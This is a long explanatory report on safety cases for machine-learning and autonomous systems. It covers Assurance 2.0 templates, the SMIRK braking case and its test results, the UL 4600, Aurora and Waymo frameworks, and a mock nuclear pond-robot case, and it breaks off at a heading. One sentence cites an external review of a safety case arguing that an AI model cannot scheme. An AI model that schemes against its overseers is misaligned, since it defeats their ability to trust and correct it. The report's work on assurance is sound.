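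Retraining may improve performance on one kind of object and worsen it on another, so the proposed evidence includes an impact assessment, tests that compare the new version with the old one, trial results, and records that the responsible people approved the revised safety case. An operator can first install the update on a few vehicles. Until the rest have it, somebody must check that vehicles running different versions behave safely around each other.

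One defeater is that engineers may struggle to define suitable tests for a modified network. They can use the impact assessment to choose candidate tests, add further tests and restrict the first deployment. Another defeater is that the system may adapt too often for the change procedure to keep up. In that case, engineers can define acceptable ranges for the parameters that change and rely on guards in the meantime. But the guards can also go out of date as the sensor or the environment changes, so their thresholds need to be reviewed too.

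In their worked example, Bloomfield and colleagues leave a doubt about retesting visible in the diagram because the new evidence might not be enough to remove it, so a diagram can be finished without the argument succeeding.

### What the templates leave to the user

Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as "scaffolding", meant to help users develop and explain their own understanding. Users have to work out the argument themselves, not just fill in the details of a finished one. Most of the report is therefore discussion, with fairly small diagrams that are of little use without the discussion.

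The authors left human factors for future work, including how people and automation share tasks. This is a serious omission for a vehicle with a remote supervisor. Their table lists the problem of a person having to take over when a guard fails, but marks it as out of scope. They also did not provide a template for machine-learning platforms (the software libraries and hardware on which a trained model runs), although they thought largely traditional methods could deal with them. Nor did they fully cover hostile attacks or the ethics of autonomous weapons.

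No one had yet fitted the templates to a specific machine. Early readers had responded well, but the authors were still checking the templates against their own criteria, such as whether a developer could produce the evidence. They planned to write an instance for a particular autonomous vehicle next.

### Later uses and Assurance 2.0

No such instance appears to have been published, but related work followed. In December 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* presented another set of templates made from the five blocks, focused on reliability. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0 and cites the Adelard templates.

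Assurance 2.0, the method behind the templates, has developed further than the templates. Its standard for a finished case is "indefeasibility". Those writing a case must search for doubts, deal with each one they find, and be satisfied that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Some doubts will remain, but the writers must have examined and consciously accepted them. One way to search is to write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, and test how strong that argument is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers used counter-cases that year to examine a Google DeepMind safety case about an AI model.

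The 2021 report did not settle how to combine many separate doubts into an overall level of confidence. In earlier work, Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby had multiplied the confidence in each sub-claim. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each, the result is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so nearly any large case would seem to deserve little confidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplication for general use and instead choose the calculation according to why the argument has several branches. They have also added a sixth block, for defeaters.

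Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of diverse evidence is directly relevant to the problem of voting sensors. Suppose that testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and a separate analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, and confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. But the reviewer may be only 90 per cent confident in the side claim that the two are diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply 99.5 by 0.9 and get about 89.5 per cent, which is less than the confidence from testing alone.

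That is too harsh if only independence is in doubt, since the tests are no worse than before. The same report gives a better lower limit for this case. Even if the two kinds of evidence overlap completely, confidence is at least as high as the stronger one gives, here 95 per cent. The second kind may have added nothing, so a developer who wants to claim more confidence has to show that it would catch different faults.

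Such numbers matter less than the logic of the case and the search for defeaters, and they do not determine how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that practitioners have to set thresholds for their own systems and risks.

Clarissa is a set of tools built by Honeywell, Adelard (now part of NCC Group), SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's project page, it can assemble parts of a safety case from templates. *Understanding* (2026), written by members of the project, explains that it can also add evidence and relevant defeaters. The members hope to reduce errors, cost and needless variation between cases. But they warn that producing cases faster could be a net loss, even with a formally correct argument, if reviewers become less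 able to challenge the argument and take responsibility for it.

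## SMIRK: a published case for a pedestrian-braking component

SMIRK is a research system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK's safety case is unusually complete. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the whole argument for the system's machine-learning component, and the project has released the code, the trained model and 185 gigabytes of images. The Adelard templates appear to have no published instance, so SMIRK is a better example of what a completed template contains.

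### The six stages of AMLAS

The SMIRK safety case uses the AMLAS template (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages of work, each ending in an argument pattern in GSN. Curly brackets in a pattern mark the blanks to be filled in.

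| Stage | Main claim in the pattern | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of the component, system and environment; the requirements |
| 2. Requirements | The model satisfies those requirements | Measurable versions of the requirements, and reasons to think they are valid |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model is sufficient | Data requirements, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checks |
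| 4. Model learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model satisfies each measurable requirement | Verification data, test results or formal proofs, and reasons for choosing these methods |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold when the component is part of the system | Integration tests, and evidence about how the system handles errors |

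AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. The first pattern includes the explicit assumption that engineers have already found the system's hazards and given the component the right requirements. If they overlooked a hazard, a team can complete all six AMLAS stages without noticing. York has a separate method, SACE, for the whole system.

In the second stage, the team turns a general need, such as noticing pedestrians in time, into numerical requirements that a tester can check. Some must cover performance, such as a maximum miss rate, and others must cover robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them, to check whether they reflect the original need.

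The data must be relevant to the operating context, complete in the variations it covers, accurately labelled and balanced. Developers train the model on one set and compare candidate models on a second. A separate team keeps the third set, the verification data, hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train a model to handle the specific images that caused failures without fixing the wider weakness. Hawkins and colleagues want the separate team to look for realistic cases that might make the model fail.

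SMIRK follows the 2021 version of the last stage, which focuses on errors that developers can predict. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds that stage around a log of assumptions about the hardware, software libraries and inputs. The user tests these assumptions after integration and monitors them throughout the component's service. A team starting today would therefore need more evidence about operation than SMIRK's team did.

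### From a hazard to the data

SMIRK's radar scans for objects ahead. If it predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one and a further check accepts the image, SMIRK brakes at full power.

At a workshop, the project's partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. They called this ghost braking and rated it slightly less severe but much harder for the driver to control. Under the system's top requirement, which covers both hazards, SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

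For the first hazard, the team required the component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away. It then set a measurable limit: the detector must miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted per image. The camera takes ten images a second, so the detector normally has several chances to detect the same person. Another requirement is therefore that, in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the detector must miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

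The team traced the 7 per cent limit to a single data requirement, that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operating context. The SMIRK team could list every type, which nobody could do for a real road, because it defined the population from the simulator's catalogue: men and women in three styles of dress, one boy and one male construction worker. Scripts moved each of the eight figures through the same 616 combinations of speed, direction and starting position.

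The data set is 50 per cent men, 37.5 per cent women and 12.5 per cent children. The team chose these shares to resemble pedestrian deaths in Sweden (57, 31 and 12 per cent) but added women to reduce possible bias. The proportions are reasonable, but every image of a child shows the same boy.

Three adults went into the development data and two into the internal test data. The verification data contains a woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker, so the detector was tested on people who were not in its training data. But their movements matched those in the training data, and little in the background changed except the clouds. This is a much less demanding test than a deliberate search for cases that break the model. The split also departs from the AMLAS data pattern, under which each set should meet the data requirements, because only the three sets together contain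 every type of pedestrian.

### The check for unfamiliar input

The second hazard led to the requirement that the component reject false detections that do not resemble its training data. SMIRK checks for these out-of-distribution inputs with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The team trained the autoencoder on the detector's training images, so it should rebuild similar images more accurately than images of unfamiliar objects. SMIRK rejects an image if the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels exceeds 0.004.

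At first the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a simple shape on the road changed too little of the image for it to detect. The final version uses only the area around the detected object, stretched to a pedestrian's usual proportions. It still could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person at close range, so SMIRK does not use the check within 10 metres.

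The check runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. It can cancel braking but cannot start it, so it does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter and leaves the driver in control. The guards in Adelard's example usually make the vehicle slow down or stop, whereas this check prevents braking. Borg and colleagues can defend that response because SMIRK only assists a human driver, who can still brake, but in a driverless car the same response would leave nobody to do so.

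### The test results

Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 verification images. The table compares the results with the limits in the requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
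| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector and the check together meet every requirement. For the sequences, however, they compared the result with a limit of 3 per cent, although the 99 per cent requirement allows only 1 per cent. The combined system fails this requirement as written. The detector alone passes it but produces too many false detections, so neither version meets all four limits. A reviewer would need to know whether the requirement contains an error or the team relaxed the test.

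The check also caused most of the misses. It cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 and rejected every geometric shape, but it raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker.

Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets its limits for them, missing 0.81 per cent within 50 metres. SMIRK does much worse with the worker, whom it misses 2,600 times, nearly always within 50 metres. He appears in about 29,000 images at that range, a third of those that show a pedestrian, so his miss rate there is about 9 per cent, above the 7 per cent limit for pedestrians as a whole. This failure matters because another requirement is that the component must identify people whatever their appearance, but it is not visible in the average.

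The autoencoder had done what it was trained to do. The worker probably looked unlike the three adults in the development data, but he was still a pedestrian. The hazard is braking for something that is not a person, yet the check measures only unfamiliarity. A safety case that relies on such a check needs evidence of how it handles unfamiliar people as well as unfamiliar objects.

The objects in SMIRK's tests were also simple: spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Rejecting them is little evidence of how SMIRK would handle a deer or a plastic bag. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) used heavy rain as the unfamiliar input for another simulated braking system. Newer checks use large, general-purpose image models. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), most of them scored almost perfectly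 on two sets of road images that combined new objects with new surroundings or weather. According to the paper, two changes together are easier to detect than one. A person in unusual clothes on a familiar road is a smaller change, and the system should still brake for them.

### Braking in the simulator

The team also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of settings, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker.

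The car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed it. The component had met its requirement, which covered when to brake, not whether the car would stop in time. A safety case for the whole car would have to address such collisions.

SMIRK also passed the same 25 scenarios with small random changes, and it never braked in the tests with geometric shapes. If the 50 pedestrian runs were independent samples of real encounters, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6 per cent of encounters. The runs support a weaker claim than this, because the team chose 25 of them for coverage and the other 25 are variations on those.

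### What the authors concede

Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the operating context narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, and that pedestrian is always upright. Even so, the case needed 34 items of evidence, including documents and data sets.

The simulator contains only what the team puts into it, so the detector encountered very few objects other than pedestrians. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question what requirements such negative examples should meet. All pedestrians in the simulator have the same radar signature, and a more realistic one might have changed the results of the braking tests. The authors expect the requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but think the data and deployment stages would change most.

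RISE assumes that the rest of the development complied with ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in car electronics, and offers no assurance for external software tools. It also excludes deliberate attacks from the case. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most records of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. An operator of a real system could not make the same compromise, because someone has to take responsibility for the safety case.

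The method also left the team to decide what level of performance was acceptable. The team took its 93 per cent limit from the AMLAS guidance, where the figure only illustrated what a requirement might look like. They checked that the figure worked for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate.

Paterson and colleagues outline such a derivation for a stop-sign detector. They start with the number of signs that a careful human driver might miss in 1,000 miles. If the driver passed 200 signs and missed one, the acceptable miss rate would be 0.5 per cent per sign. The engineer would then work out how many images of each sign the detector receives and how many of them it must get right. Paterson and colleagues still list choosing precise measures as an open problem for AMLAS.

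The team had to discuss what counts as a correct detection. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the team compares it with the true box. A detection is correct if the area the boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. A loose box around a distant child therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right. Borg and colleagues found this so confusing for newcomers that they recommend internal training on it.

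### What outsiders can check

Readers can check much of the arithmetic from the paper alone. For example, one table lists 2,972 misses within 50 metres with the check switched on, but 2,972 is the figure for 80 metres. Two other tables give the 50-metre figure as 2,927, which fits the totals. The error does not change the verdict, but readers could not have found it from a summary containing only "all requirements met".

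RISE's repository has commands for training and evaluating the detector and the autoencoder. An outsider could measure how often SMIRK misses the worker, try another threshold, or add him to the training data and see whether the problem disappears. Repeating the braking tests also requires ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator.

Some of the most important claims are harder to check. Readers cannot confirm from the open files that the workshop found every serious hazard, or that the developers never saw the verification data. Now that this data is public, it can no longer serve as a hidden test for the next model.

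The images are available through AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, and other researchers have extended them. Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) considered single pedestrians too unrepresentative of city junctions, so in *PCICF* they created 104 sequences with up to three people crossing from each side, which they use to classify crossings in real video. This makes the data more useful, but the safety case would still need new requirements and tests to cover groups.

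### Other AMLAS cases

Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK case as independent evidence about their method, and Borg and colleagues believe it was the first complete application of it by people outside the York team. York researchers have also published a full case for a wildfire alert system. That system's two main hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, closely match SMIRK's.

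Others have adapted the method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists a version for agile development, in which teams work in short cycles. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) changes the stages to suit systems that learn by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones.

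An AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer has gone further than SMIRK, into clinical trials and clinical use. According to Paterson and colleagues, its deployment revealed a hazard the designers had not identified. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team therefore returned to the hazard analysis, which the first AMLAS pattern assumes to be correct.

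## Safety case frameworks for driverless cars and trucks

SMIRK's safety case covers one component of a car that still has a driver. A company that removes the driver needs a safety case that covers the whole vehicle and the people who maintain it, assist it remotely and decide when it may go out. Several companies have published frameworks for such safety cases. In 2025 one of them, Aurora, used its framework to justify running heavy trucks in Texas with no human driving. The public material covers the claims at length but includes very little evidence for them.

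### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard from 2020 for autonomous products, including vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories, a standards organisation, developed it with Edge Case Research, a safety consultancy. It lists topics that a safety case must address, with many prompts about things a developer may have overlooked, but prescribes no design or particular test. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which covers a draft of the standard, gives the example of a developer who claims that a vehicle detects its surroundings acceptably. The developer must support the claim with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but has some freedom over how to measure them.

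UL 4600 also leaves the meaning of "safe" largely to the developer. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a vehicle is safe under the standard if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case. The person who writes the case therefore both defines acceptable risk and argues that the vehicle meets that definition, so a reviewer has to question both the definition and the argument.

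UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Suppose a vehicle has 200 hazards that would each cause one death in 10 billion miles. Each looks negligible alone, but together they would cause two deaths per 100 million miles. That is worse than the rate for human drivers in the United States, which is about 1.1 to 1.4 according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

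### The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

A list of topics is not yet an argument. Edge Case Research supplies one in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), a template for cases that comply with UL 4600. Its top claim is that the "autonomous driver", meaning the system that replaces the human one, is safe enough to operate in its operating context. (Road-vehicle engineers call this the operational design domain.) Three claims support it:

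1. "Live It Right": the organisations that build and operate the vehicle manage safety well and have a sound safety culture.
2. "Engineer It Right": the developers found the hazards, designed against them and tested the result by rigorous methods.
3. "Operate It Right": operating restrictions are in place, and the operator finds and deals with hazards that appear in service.

Wagner and Carlan want driverless vehicles to be safer than human drivers, but a developer can't demonstrate this before launch because serious crashes are too rare. They therefore propose a "positive trust balance". The developer predicts that the risk is low enough, based on tests, engineering rigour, safety culture and a commitment to learn from operation, and keeps checking the prediction after launch.

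The prediction comes partly from fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps in front of the vehicle once in 1,000 miles, the vehicle fails to detect one such pedestrian in 10,000, and a back-up brake fails in one of every 100 such cases. If the failures are independent, the vehicle should hit a pedestrian once in a billion miles. That rate is too low to check directly, but the rate of missed pedestrians is easier to check. If it were really one in 1,000, the fleet should record its first miss after about a million miles instead of the predicted ten million, and the developer could correct the estimate long before a collision.

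Wagner and Carlan attach measurements they call safety performance indicators to claims throughout the case. Leading indicators, such as the rate of sensor faults, give early warning, while lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, measure harm. If an indicator passes its limit, the claim it is attached to may be false, and the operator may have to ground the fleet.

Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that confidence in the indicators is low at launch for lack of data. The method's weakness is that the public is exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates. They do forbid setting a low standard at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

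The first nine levels of the argument are public. Edge Case Research has not published its templates for the supporting documents, such as hazard analyses, and as of 2024 it had not published its catalogues of indicators and detailed argument patterns either. An outsider can therefore see which claims need evidence, but not what Edge Case Research would accept as good evidence. The framework did not yet cover cybersecurity.

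### Aurora's and Waymo's frameworks

Uber's self-driving division was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, according to Wagner and Carlan. Aurora bought the division in 2021 and adopted its framework. The first version Aurora published (2021) divides the claim that its vehicle is acceptably safe on public roads into five claims: the vehicle drives proficiently in normal conditions, it responds safely to its own failures, it copes with misuse and unavoidable events, the company keeps improving its safety, and the company is trustworthy.

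Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Its framework has three layers: the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour, and its operation as a service. For each layer, Waymo identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes a further step, the Case Credibility Assessment, which tests whether the argument and its evidence deserve trust. The framework also emphasises continuing checks, as Waymo did before introducing it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company monitored deployed vehicles against the measures it had used to approve them.

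| Framework | Meaning of "safe enough" | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Autonomy | A well-supported prediction of low risk, checked in service | Nine levels of claims | Templates for supporting documents |
| Aurora | No unreasonable risk, as judged by the company's Safety Review Board | Four levels of claims; safety reports | Lower claims and most of the evidence |
| Waymo | No unreasonable risk, judged against criteria for each layer | The method; crash studies | The complete case |

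Wagner and Carlan note that what counts as "unreasonable" risk depends on how much risk an organisation is willing to take. British law also requires even a tolerable risk to be ALARP. A framework for vehicle trials from Zenzic, a British organisation, uses ALARP. A nuclear licensee could borrow the structure of an American case, but would have to add the comparison of options that ALARP requires.

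### How Aurora closed its case

Aurora selects from its full set of claims those that apply to a particular truck and type of operation, which it calls tailoring. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving on public roads with an operator behind the wheel and almost 500 without one. An operator can take over in many failures that the company would otherwise have to address individually.

Each claim goes to a team, which collects evidence such as test results, training procedures or audits. Assessors then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a claim as "closed" once the associated requirement has passed its tests. If the requirement fails, the risk may be resolved, reduced or accepted through the Safety Review Board. A closed case can therefore include known risks that senior managers chose to accept. This is normal in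 safety engineering, but the public cannot see which risks were accepted.

The Safety Review Board consists of Aurora's own leaders. In 2024 TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, spent two months auditing Aurora's safety management system and confirmed that it was effective. That audit supports the claims about the organisation, but it did not cover the whole safety case. A nuclear licensee would also face a regulator that could refuse permission.

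The case for the launch covered one route, between terminals in Dallas and Houston, at speeds of up to 75 miles per hour and in sustained winds of up to 25 miles per hour. It excluded icy roads. The evidence included a study of fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on that route from 2018 to 2022. Aurora simulated these crashes and concluded that its system would have prevented all 29 that were started by a vehicle the system could have been driving. The study is useful evidence that the system avoids mistakes people make, but not that it avoids mistakes only a computer would make, because those don't appear in records of human crashes.

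Aurora launched the service at the end of April 2025, after closing its safety case, and FleetOwner reported 1,200 driverless miles in the first days. In mid-May an observer moved into the driver's seat, though not to drive. *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025), by Aurora's chief executive, explains that the truck maker PACCAR had asked for the observer because of prototype parts in its vehicle. Urmson considered the observer unnecessary and cited nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Axios reported the change in *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025), and PACCAR declined to comment.

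Outsiders can't tell which company was right, because neither has published its analysis of the parts. Test counts don't resolve the question, since a million tests of the driving software would reveal little about a prototype steering component. The disagreement shows why Wagner and Carlan want safety cases to have defined interfaces, in which each supplier states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the other's equipment. A robot arm from one company mounted on another company's vehicle would need the same kind of interface.

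Aurora has since closed safety cases for several releases, according to *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025). In July 2026 it introduced trucks from another manufacturer, International, that need no human in the cab (*Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, Transport Topics, 2026). Aurora's rules require a newly tailored safety case for each new vehicle platform.

Kodiak, another trucking company, described its driverless safety case as 93 per cent complete in September 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). Such a percentage is useful for managing the work but is a poor measure of safety, because the unfinished 7 per cent may include the hardest claims. In October 2025, Aurora and other members of an industry consortium published guidance on writing the lowest-level claims, which evidence has to support directly.

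### Which road rules require a safety case

No federal regulation of automated driving systems required Aurora to write its safety case. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, only encourages developers to publish safety assessments. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (March 2026), the law firm Sidley noted that there was still no such regulation, though a bill in Congress would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

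On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two texts that centre on a safety case, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States. The other is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

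According to Sidley, the draft global text would require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, define the operating context, and submit claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence would have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and the manufacturer would have to justify trusting the simulator. After launch, the manufacturer would have to monitor the vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities. The draft contains general rules, such as a requirement that the system not cause a collision, but no numerical limits. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), reports that performance must at least match that of a competent human driver. The safety case therefore has to define how to measure this.

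Neither text has immediate force. Each party to the 1998 agreement decides how to put the global regulation into its own law, and Sidley thought the United States almost certainly would not adopt it. For the UN Regulation, a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month objection period on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had suggested it would take effect within about a month of the June vote.

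Britain is a party to the 1958 agreement, so the regulation will apply there unless the government objects or opts out. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard in domestic law, which is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to later regulations, so any duty to submit a safety case would come from those.

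### What fleet mileage can show

The best public data comes from Waymo. By the end of 2025 its taxis had covered 170.7 million miles with no human driver, and they passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Kusano and colleagues, who include Waymo staff, compared the taxis' reported crashes with rates for human drivers. Driverless companies must report minor bumps that people often don't report, so the researchers adjusted the human figures for under-reporting, and also for types of vehicle and road. Over the first 7.1 million miles, the taxis had 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their later study, which covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of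 crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance data provides a check that does not depend on crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. Liability claims mostly leave out crashes that were clearly someone else's fault, so insurance studies and crash-report studies measure different things, and their agreement makes the result more convincing.

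Deaths are much rarer than crashes. The table shows how many of each would occur over various distances at rough US averages of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. Taxis in cities and trucks on motorways have different rates, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| Distance | Expected crashes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 million miles (Aurora, to June 2026) | 0.9 | 0.006 |
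| 7.1 million miles (first Waymo study) | 15 | 0.09 |
| 56.7 million miles (second Waymo study) | 119 | 0.7 |
| 200 million miles (Waymo, to February 2026) | 420 | 2.5 |

Waymo's record is strong evidence on injuries, but even 200 million miles is barely enough to compare death rates. Aurora's mileage, reported by EV Magazine, is too low to support a statistical claim about injuries or deaths, so its safety case has to rely on engineering arguments, simulation and supervised driving. Aurora itself rejected mileage as the main proof of safety in 2021, adding that a company relying on mileage alone would have to drive all the miles again after each change to the software or hardware.

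In a safety case, crash data is a lagging indicator that supports the top claim for the cities and software versions it came from. To use it for a new version, an operator must argue that the change did not make the old results irrelevant. Moving to a snowy city needs a similar argument. The breakdown by crash type matters because an average can hide a problem, as SMIRK's average hid the construction worker. If one type of crash had become more common, the operator would know which part of the case to reopen.

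### Why nuclear robots cannot follow the same route

Driving 200 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour takes 10 million hours. A nuclear site with ten robots, each working 500 hours a year, would need 2,000 years to match that. Pooling records from many sites would help less than it does for Waymo's taxis, which are nearly identical and do one job, because engineers often build or adapt a nuclear robot for a single pond or cell. A thousand hours of operation in clear water is weak evidence of how safely a robot would work in a pond full of sludge.

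Robots that sort radioactive waste also lack a good human baseline. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and police and insurers record crashes. Nobody has comparable records of people sorting radioactive waste by hand, and in some places radiation has prevented people from ever doing the job. The accidents that matter most are also rare, so a record with no accidents would be expected from both a safe robot and a fairly unsafe one.

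The leading indicators transfer better because a site can count lost signals, position errors and unplanned stops, which may happen often enough to measure within weeks. It can also rehearse dangerous situations in a mock-up without radioactive material. Another option is to claim less reliability. If an emergency stop needs to work only nine times in ten, a team could run the 29 failure-free tests needed in a day, provided that the tests are realistic and the safety argument relies on other protection for the rest.

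## A mock case for a survey robot in a nuclear storage pond

The mock case by Chris Anderson and Louise Dennis, of the University of Manchester, relies on a robot's design instead of an operating record. Anderson (2022) published the argument online as *Safety Case Framework for Autonomous Robotics for Nuclear*, a set of linked pages with one for each node. Anderson and Dennis explained it in their 2023 paper. ONR and Sellafield Ltd, whose site holds about 85 per cent of the UK's nuclear waste, commented on the case.

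The robot is an imaginary boat that surveys a spent nuclear fuel pond more than 10 metres deep. It carries sonar, a laser rangefinder and a camera with an image classifier. Anderson and Dennis based it loosely on Lilypad, a real surface vehicle developed for inspecting such ponds.

The case builds on *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper from RAIN (Robotics and AI in Nuclear), the research programme that also funded the mock case. Matt Luckcuck and colleagues at Maynooth University, the University of Manchester and ONR wrote the paper. They recommend that engineers be able to analyse the software that decides what a robot does, such as turn or stop. Machine learning may interpret the camera images, but a simpler "governor" should check its output before anything reaches the motors. They also advise developers to use their strongest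 methods on the components that matter most for safety, keep remote control as a backup, and avoid systems that go on learning after deployment.

### The top claim and its branches

The top claim is that the boat is adequately safe to map the pond without an operator's intervention, under stated assumptions. Six branches support the claim:

1. The dutyholder compared the options and had good reasons to choose an autonomous robot.
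2. The hazard analysis is complete, and there is a plan for controlling each hazard.
3. The safety requirements follow correctly from the hazards.
4. The design meets the requirements.
5. Staff operate the robot within an adequate safety management system.
6. The developers followed the relevant standards and good practice.

The hazards fall into four groups: radiological, conventional, physical and cyber security. They include effects on the rest of the site, such as a short circuit that disables other equipment.

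Anderson's top-level argument contains most of the reasoning about options. Sediment makes it hard to survey the pond with a camera hung from a crane, and an autonomous boat lets the operator leave the pondside. The map should also shorten the clean-up, because workers can go straight to the most important places. But a first research deployment may not produce useful data, and a boat that breaks down may become radioactive waste. The boat could also splash contaminated water or hit something. Anderson considers a collision with the fuel a minor issue because a crane gripper working without a map could do similar or worse damage. The gripper will still enter the pond after the survey, though, so the boat adds to the risk unless the map saves enough gripper work to offset this.

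Anderson's list of assumptions limits the case to the boat's physical presence and movement and excludes any risk from the data it collects. This exclusion is awkward because much of the expected safety benefit comes from that data. If workers go to the wrong part of the pond because the map is wrong, the case does not account for the radiation dose they receive. The list also calls for separate safety cases for commissioning, operation, recovery, maintenance and disposal.

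Many nodes are placeholders. In the options branch, Anderson left blanks for the depth of the survey, the objects the robot can identify, and how much better it is than a camera on a crane. The evidence node for the operating method supports five other nodes, including the main claims about hazards and requirements, but has no document behind it. The design argument for the more complex of two collision systems has blanks for the safety margin, the running-in period and the time between routine tests. Anderson and Dennis also assume that a study has already found an autonomous robot necessary, so the diagram has a place for the ALARP comparison, but nobody has made it.

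### What a collision could do

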